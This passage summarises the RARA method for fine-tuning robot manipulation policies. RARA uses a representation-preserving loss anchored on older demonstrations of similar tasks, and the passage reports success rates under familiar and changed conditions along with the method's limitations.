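Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can also make a policy depend on the conditions in which people recorded them. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RARA*, try to prevent this by using older demonstrations of similar tasks. For a robot learning to open a blender, these might show it taking the lid off a pot. The method first matches the policy's internal representation of each new image to those of older images from the same stage of a similar movement. It then fine-tunes the policy with the loss

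$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \text{older demonstrations}}\left[d\big(h_\theta(o),\, h_{\text{pre}}(o)\big)\right]$$

where $h_\theta(o)$ is the current representation of observation $o$, $h_{\text{pre}}(o)$ is its representation before fine-tuning, and $d$ measures the difference. The second term protects what the policy learned from the older demonstrations without requiring it to copy their actions.

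Kang and colleagues fine-tuned policies on 13 simulated and real tasks, using 50 to 100 demonstrations per task, and then tested them without further updates. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, RARA raised the average success rate by 9.5 percentage points in familiar conditions and by 13.6 points with new cameras, backgrounds, objects or object positions. On four simulated tasks, ordinary fine-tuning achieved 67.4% in familiar conditions and 47.3% in changed ones, while RARA achieved 76.0% and 58.3%. RARA's success rate still fell by about 18 points when conditions changed.

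When the older demonstrations were chosen at random, success in changed conditions on those four tasks fell to 34.9%, well below ordinary fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues also found that protecting old representations can hurt performance if the older demonstrations show a different skill. The method is therefore better suited to doing a familiar kind of task in new surroundings than to learning a new and easier way of doing it.
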